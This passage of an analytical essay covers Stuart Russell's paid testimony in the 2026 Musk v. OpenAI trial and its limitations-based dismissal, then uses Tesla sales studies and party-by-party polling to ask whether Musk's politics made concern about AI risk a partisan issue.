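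Gonzalez Rogers had pointed out a different irony to Molo, that his client knew the risks and was still building a company "in the exact same space" (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*). She suspected that plenty of people did not want to put the future of humanity in Musk's hands. Then she barred any mention of extinction or catastrophe. She said a federal court might one day hold a trial on whether AI had damaged humanity, but this trial was about a charitable trust.

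The judge made her widely reported remark about xAI to the lawyers in passing. The jury didn't hear it and it played no part in the outcome, so it shouldn't be mistaken for a judgment on Musk's sincerity. She also said that there were risks, "sure", but ruled that they had little to do with whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

### Russell's testimony and the verdict

Russell testified on Monday 4 May. He talked about racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs, disinformation, and chatbot users who become so attached that they develop psychosis. He was not allowed to discuss extinction, so the most relevant part of his testimony was about competition. He said the first company to reach AGI would gain a growing lead, and a handful of companies might come to control most of the world's economic activity. With so much at stake, safety might become "a secondary consideration". Nobody knew how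 to make such systems safe, he said, but each company felt it had to be in the race. Musk had told the governors nearly the same thing nine years earlier.

On cross-examination, a lawyer told Russell that Tesla was also trying to build AGI and asked whether the same incentives would apply to Musk. Russell said he didn't know what Tesla was doing, but if the lawyer was right, "then, yes". He could hardly have answered otherwise, but his answer hurt Musk, who was paying him, and that makes it one of the more believable statements at the trial.

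Russell's evidence was of limited use to Musk because he had not come to examine OpenAI's corporate documents or safety policies. He could explain why a company might neglect safety, but not whether OpenAI had. eWEEK's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) makes this criticism while granting that his background gave the warning credibility. OpenAI later called Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who sits on its board. He testified that about 200 people at the company worked on safety and that in his experience it had not put profit first. Both professors had a connection to the side that called them.

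The jury never had to choose between them, because on 18 May the nine jurors found, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. He had two or three years to sue, depending on the claim, from when he knew or should have known about the alleged wrong. Microsoft's lawyer had shown the jury a September 2020 post in which Musk wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk said Altman had reassured him afterwards. The jury's finding was only advisory, but the judge accepted it at once and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

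According to The Decoder (2026), the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits and never reached the allegations themselves. So the court did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission, or whether Musk had sued out of concern for humanity or for xAI. Musk announced an appeal and called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge". In June he lost again when another judge dismissed xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). That suit had nothing to do with safety and makes the companies' rivalry hard to overlook.

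Neither Musk nor Altman came out of the trial looking trustworthy. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that protesters against both men gathered regularly outside the courthouse. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said the trial was a reminder of how much the future of AI depends on a very small group of powerful people and their rivalries.

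### A scientist on a billionaire's payroll

Musk's side paid Russell $5,000 an hour, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. *Stuart Russell Testifies for Elon Musk at $5,000/Hour*, from The CSR Journal, a minor outlet, reports that this rate covered up to 40 hours of preparation and that he earned $1,500 an hour after that. He expected about $235,000 in all, which implies about 63 hours of work. That was a fifth of his income for the year, and the money came through Musk's family office. AIChief's *We now have a very boring expert witness testifying to AI risks*, which reposts a live update from The Verge, gives the higher rate as $4,000.

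Parties in American lawsuits routinely pay their expert witnesses, and OpenAI called paid experts of its own. Russell's fee of $5,000 an hour is large, but it can't have given him his opinions. He had put his name to much the same warning with Hawking in 2014, and to the pause letter in 2023, before anyone offered him the fee. He would evidently have warned about AI without Musk's money, and here that counts in his favour. Unlike the salesman in the example, who warns whatever the facts are because it pays him to, Russell formed his view through decades of research.

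Russell's testimony in Oakland therefore adds little to the evidence that AI is dangerous, but it doesn't weaken his earlier warnings. A juror or newspaper reader who had never heard of him, however, would see a professor being paid a large sum by the richest man in the world in a lawsuit against that man's competitor, and would be sensible to discount what he says. Russell's group had also won the largest project grant in FLI's 2015 programme. Musk didn't choose the winners, but a hostile writer could easily make the two payments look like a pattern.

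Russell also got little in return beyond the money. He had agreed to explain the danger to a jury with the world's press in the room, but the judge excluded the part of his testimony that he and Musk considered most important. Reporters were more bored than hostile. The Verge's reporter called him "very boring", wondered what his testimony had to do with the dispute, and suggested that he was an expensive way for Musk's lawyers to use up time.

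The damage to Russell's standing is probably modest, because the people who judge AI research are mostly other researchers, and they knew his views long before the trial. It could be greater among politicians and the public, who value scientists largely for their impartiality. Bengio and Russell were useful to the pause letter because nobody could say that they wanted to catch up with OpenAI. After May 2026 an opponent can say that Russell took about $235,000 from Musk, who did want to catch up. Russell could have avoided most of this by testifying for free or giving the fee away.

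## Did Musk's politics make AI risk a partisan issue?

By the time Russell testified for him in 2026, Musk was OpenAI's rival and one of the most divisive political figures in the United States. Most Democrats had come to dislike him intensely. He was also the most famous person warning about AI, so their dislike of him might have led them to dismiss the warning.

A *partisan cue* is a signal, such as a politician's or celebrity's endorsement, from which people infer their party's position on an issue. Few voters have time to study AI, so many may borrow an opinion from someone they trust or reject one they associate with an opponent. If they hear that Musk fears AI, a Democrat might decide that fearing AI is for Republicans, and a Republican might take the danger more seriously for the same reason. The experiments with unnamed scientists and journalists couldn't test this.

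Experiments with real politicians suggest that cues are weaker than this implies. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023), in *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, played excerpts from speeches on immigration to some of their 13,000 Democratic and Republican participants. Some heard Barack Obama or Donald Trump, while others heard an actor read the same words without learning whose they were. In nearly every case, most of the persuasion came from the words. Hearing the president himself added to the effect only when he argued against his party's usual line to his own supporters, and then it accounted for 44% to 60% of the change in their views. Democrats reacted similarly to Trump's words whether he or the actor spoke them.

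A more recent experiment found that people do discount a source they think is against them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT, which tried to argue them out of a mistaken belief about economics. Beforehand, some participants read that the chatbot had learned from sources skewed towards the other party, and saw a picture of Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians. This made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive. These participants argued back more, but on average they still moved towards ChatGPT's position.

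If Musk's name had the same effect on Democrats, a warning from him that would otherwise have persuaded ten people would persuade about seven. Democrats who heard him would still end up more worried than if they had heard nothing. AI risk would become a partisan issue only if people held Musk's politics against the idea itself, even when they heard it from someone else.

### Musk's turn to the right

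Musk's politics became much more visible after he completed his purchase of Twitter in October 2022, laid off many of its staff and relaxed its moderation of far-right accounts. He endorsed Trump in July 2024, minutes after a gunman shot at him at a rally in Pennsylvania. Musk had also helped to start a pro-Trump campaign fund, Miller (2024) noted that week in *Musk’s Endorsement of Trump Suggests X Won't Remain "Politically Neutral"*. He gave about $300 million to Republican candidates in the 2024 election and then, in early 2025, ran Trump's cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency in all but name, according to Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025) in *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*.

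The Dispatch (2025) published a series of polls that shows how each party's opinion of him changed.

| Poll | Democrats favourable | Democrats unfavourable | Republicans favourable | Republicans unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 31% | 37% | 63% | 11% |
| January 2023 | 18% | 63% | 64% | 18% |
| November 2024 | 15% | 75% | 79% | 11% |
| February 2025 | 13% | 82% | 75% | 16% |

Most of the decline in Democrats' opinion of Musk came before January 2023, two months before he signed the pause letter and a year and a half before he endorsed Trump. Republicans had liked him all along. NBC's polls, which Gillingham and colleagues cite, start earlier and show a bigger change in both parties. In August 2021, about half of each party had neither a positive nor a negative view of him. By March 2025, 92% of Democrats had a negative view and 75% of Republicans had a positive one.

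Musk also lost some Republican support when he fell out with Trump in June 2025. Within a week, his favourable rating among Republicans dropped from 76% to 67%, according to The Hill's *Musk favorability among Republicans drops after Trump feud*. In January 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 58% of American adults had an unfavourable view of him and 38% a favourable one.

If these feelings had spread to AI risk, Democrats should have become less concerned about AI from late 2022, or Republicans more concerned. At the very least, Democrats' concern should have fallen relative to Republicans'.

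### What happened to electric cars

Researchers have measured this kind of spread much more carefully for electric cars. Before 2022, Musk was the face of the electric car in America, and Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to buy a Tesla. Gillingham and colleagues, four economists at Yale, compared monthly vehicle registrations in Democratic and Republican counties before and after he bought Twitter.

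A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, because demand for Teslas had already been growing faster in Democratic counties. The study accounts for this in two ways, one of which is to assume that the earlier trend would have continued. Before October 2022, the gap in monthly sales between an imaginary all-Democratic county and an all-Republican one widened by about 0.15 Teslas a month for every 10,000 registered vehicles. Afterwards it narrowed by about 0.05 a month. The difference, 0.2, is the estimated effect of Musk's politics, and it accumulates each month. In a county with 100,000 vehicles where Democrats win 60% of the vote, monthly sales two years later would be lower by 0.2 × 24 × 0.6 × 10, or about 29 Teslas, than if the trend had continued.

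The other method compared Teslas with rival electric and hybrid cars. Until October 2022, the partisan gap in demand for Teslas moved roughly in step with the gap for the other cars, and then the two diverged. The economists attributed the divergence to Musk but halved the estimate, because a buyer who switches from a Tesla to a rival changes both totals.

They concluded that without Musk's partisanship, Tesla would have sold 67% to 83% more cars in the United States between October 2022 and April 2025, or 1 million to 1.26 million more vehicles. They also concluded that his partisanship raised other automakers' sales of electric and hybrid cars by 17% to 22%. Buyers bought almost exactly one of these cars for every Tesla they rejected.

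The size of the loss is doubtful. It implies that Americans would otherwise have bought at least a million Teslas a year, but the company sold only about 671,000 in 2023, its best year. Industry analysts were sceptical for this reason, according to Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025), though one of the economists replied that Tesla could have built the extra cars. The first method also extends a straight line for two and a half years, and demand rarely grows so steadily for so long. The evidence that Tesla lost sales at all is much stronger, because two methods with different assumptions both found a loss.

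A survey experiment found the same pattern in what people said they wanted. *Elon Musk’s political persona linked to waning interest in Teslas among liberals* (Petrova, 2025) describes four surveys that Alexandra Flores of Williams College and her colleagues ran between November 2023 and March 2025, with 500 to 700 Americans in each. They asked some people how likely they were to buy "an electric vehicle" next time and asked others about "a Tesla". Liberals were keen on an electric vehicle but reluctant to buy a Tesla, and those who disliked Musk most were the most reluctant. Conservatives didn't want either, so Musk's politics had driven away liberal customers without attracting conservative ones.

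Flores and her colleagues also found that liberals had become slightly less keen on electric cars in general. This is the closest this research comes to what people feared for AI risk, that dislike of Musk would spread to everything he stands for. But Democrats still registered plenty of electric cars from other companies.

In December 2024 Musk endorsed the far-right German party Alternative für Deutschland. *Political Identity and Consumer Behaviour* (Buggle, Butschek and Tenschert, 2026) estimates that Tesla's German sales in the first half of 2025 were about 63% lower than they would otherwise have been, with a smaller drop in right-leaning districts. The economists found no measurable gain or loss in sales for other electric brands within seven months. But private Tesla owners in left-leaning districts were no more likely than those elsewhere to put their cars up for sale.

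### Why AI risk is not a Tesla

Rival brands protected the electric car in America from the effects of Musk's politics. A Democrat who wanted one for the sake of the climate could buy it without giving Musk any money, and the climate argument had never depended on him. Similarly, anyone who can't stand Musk can hear much the same warning about AI from Bengio, Hinton or Russell.

People may not know that AI risk has advocates other than Musk. While every car buyer can see that other companies make electric cars, most headlines about the pause letter named Musk but not Bengio. Electric cars also appealed to liberals long before Musk moved to the right, whereas AI risk wasn't associated with either party in 2022. Political cues have more influence on people who haven't made up their minds. For both reasons, Musk might have done more damage to the cause of reducing AI risk than to electric cars.

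Other differences suggest the opposite. A Tesla is expensive and visible to the neighbours, so it can embarrass a Democrat in a way that a private worry about AI can't. Worrying about AI also doesn't involve paying Musk, as buying a Tesla does.

The comparison with electric cars is weakest on Musk's own position. He sold electric cars and praised them, but he warns about AI while also building it. A Democrat who dislikes him might dismiss the danger because he believes in it, or fear AI more because he is one of the people making it.

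### Concern about AI by party

Democrats became more worried about AI during the years in which they turned against Musk. The share who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Republican concern fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, to 50%, although Musk was their ally by then. Republicans had been about 15 points more concerned than Democrats in both 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025), but the gap had closed by 2025.

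Both parties therefore moved in the opposite direction from what contagion predicts. Musk may still have had an effect, because Democratic concern might have risen even faster without him. Pew's question also covers everything from chatbots to lost jobs, and a person can be concerned about AI without thinking about extinction. But opinions of Musk changed so much that a large effect would have shown up in four years of polling. Engagious's focus groups also fit this, since liberals found a warning that named Musk fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

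Several later surveys break down their results by party. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,519 adults surveyed for the University of Wisconsin–Madison in October 2025. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,397 adults surveyed in March 2026, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,320 surveyed in June and July.

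| Survey | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 47% |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026 | AI will be bad for the United States over ten years | 41% | 36% |
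| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 88% | 59% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026 | Government has regulated AI too little | 80% | 58% |

In three of the four surveys, the parties differ by five points or less on whether AI is worrying. In the Wisconsin survey, age mattered far more than party, with 57% of people aged 18 to 25 seeing AI as very or extremely risky, compared with 44% of those over 65. Quinnipiac is the exception. It found a 21-point gap between the parties, but mostly in how strongly people are concerned. When the "somewhat concerned" are included, the figures are 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans.

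The parties differ more about regulation, but they already did before Musk had much to do with it. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and again in 2023. Democrats and Republicans expected similar effects from AI. In 2022, 75% of the Democrats and 43% of the Republicans wanted the government to regulate it, and a year later 84% and 68% did. The gap halved, from 32 points to 16, in the year when ChatGPT appeared and Musk bought Twitter and signed the pause letter.

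Where AI has become more partisan since then, Trump explains the change better than Musk does. In 2024, with Joe Biden in the White House, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, with Trump back in office, it was 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. The parties had swapped places within two years, the kind of shift a strong partisan cue produces.

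Opinions of the AI companies have split by party as well. In an annual poll described by The Washington Times (2026), OpenAI's reputation was one point better among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points better in 2026. Nvidia and Meta have also become more popular with Republicans relative to Democrats. The Trump administration's enthusiasm for the industry is a likely reason Republicans warmed to OpenAI. Loyalty to Musk can't be the reason, since he was suing the company. Anthropic had a gap of only one point. It had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and Trump then barred it from federal agencies.

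Musk may still have added to Democrats' distrust of AI in 2025, when he was both working for Trump and running xAI. If so, he made them more worried about AI, although some people had feared that his politics would lead Democrats to dismiss the warnings. None of these polls can separate his influence from Trump's.

### Do people see AI scientists as partisan?

In 2025, AI was still a far less partisan issue in the United States than climate science. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys of thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025. Political ideology accounted for 31% of the variation in how people rated climate scientists, but only 2% to 7% for AI scientists. The study's lead author, Dror Walter, concluded that AI had not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

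AI scientists aren't popular, despite being non-partisan. They scored 2.97 out of 5 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.62 for climate scientists and about 3.6 for scientists in general. They scored lowest on whether their work avoids unintended consequences, with 2.26 in 2024 and 2.33 in 2025, compared with 2.99 for climate scientists.

The survey was about AI scientists as a group, most of whom build the technology, so these low scores don't necessarily reflect on the scientists who warn about it. Someone who rates AI scientists poorly because they fear the research will have dangerous side effects largely agrees with Russell, but the scores can't show whether they would trust him.

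### Sacks and the other billionaires

Republicans close to Trump attacked the AI safety movement as partisan, but their targets were billionaires other than Musk. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump adviser, wrote on X that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded with $1 billion from wealthy effective altruists, according to Fortune (2025).

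Sacks took the figure from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the researcher who thinks journalists write too much about extinction. She had listed hundreds of groups that want strict rules or a moratorium on advanced AI, and traced much of their money to a few donors. They included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, as well as Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Musk, who had paid for most of the field's first grants but would have fitted badly into a story about left-wing money, isn't among the four donors Fortune names.

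Open Philanthropy rejected the accusation that it was spreading science-fiction doom, and described its work as non-partisan, Fortune reported.

Sacks was right that a few rich people pay for much of the movement. FLI got most of its money from Buterin, and it is fair to ask what such donors want, as it is with Musk. But Sacks also claimed that their money had created the public's distrust, which polls don't support. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023 and still 52% in June 2026. Nearly all the increase came in the year after ChatGPT's release. The pause letter and the extinction statement also came out that year, so the donors may have contributed. But if their money were creating the distrust, concern would probably have kept rising, and it was no higher three years later.

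The Bull Moose Project, a conservative campaign group, has since made the bigger accusation that AI safety is the start of a Democratic money machine. *The $43 Billion Machine* says the donors behind it have given more than $611 million to political causes, 99.8% of it to Democrats. Donors have promised most of the $43 billion but not yet given it, and much of what they have given had nothing to do with AI. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* points out that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a major funder of global public health and animal welfare.

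The figure for political donations is harder to dismiss, because Moskovitz is a well-known Democratic donor even if the group has exaggerated the amount. Open Philanthropy's claim to be non-partisan is about its grants, and it could be true while its main funder gives his own political money to one side. Republicans who dislike those donations have an understandable reason to be suspicious of the research he funds.

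So far, the attacks haven't turned Republican voters against regulating AI. In June 2026, seven months after Sacks's post, 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. The AI Policy Institute, which commissioned that poll, favours caution about AI. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which has no such stake, found that 53% of Republicans in early 2026 and 58% that summer thought the government had regulated AI too little.
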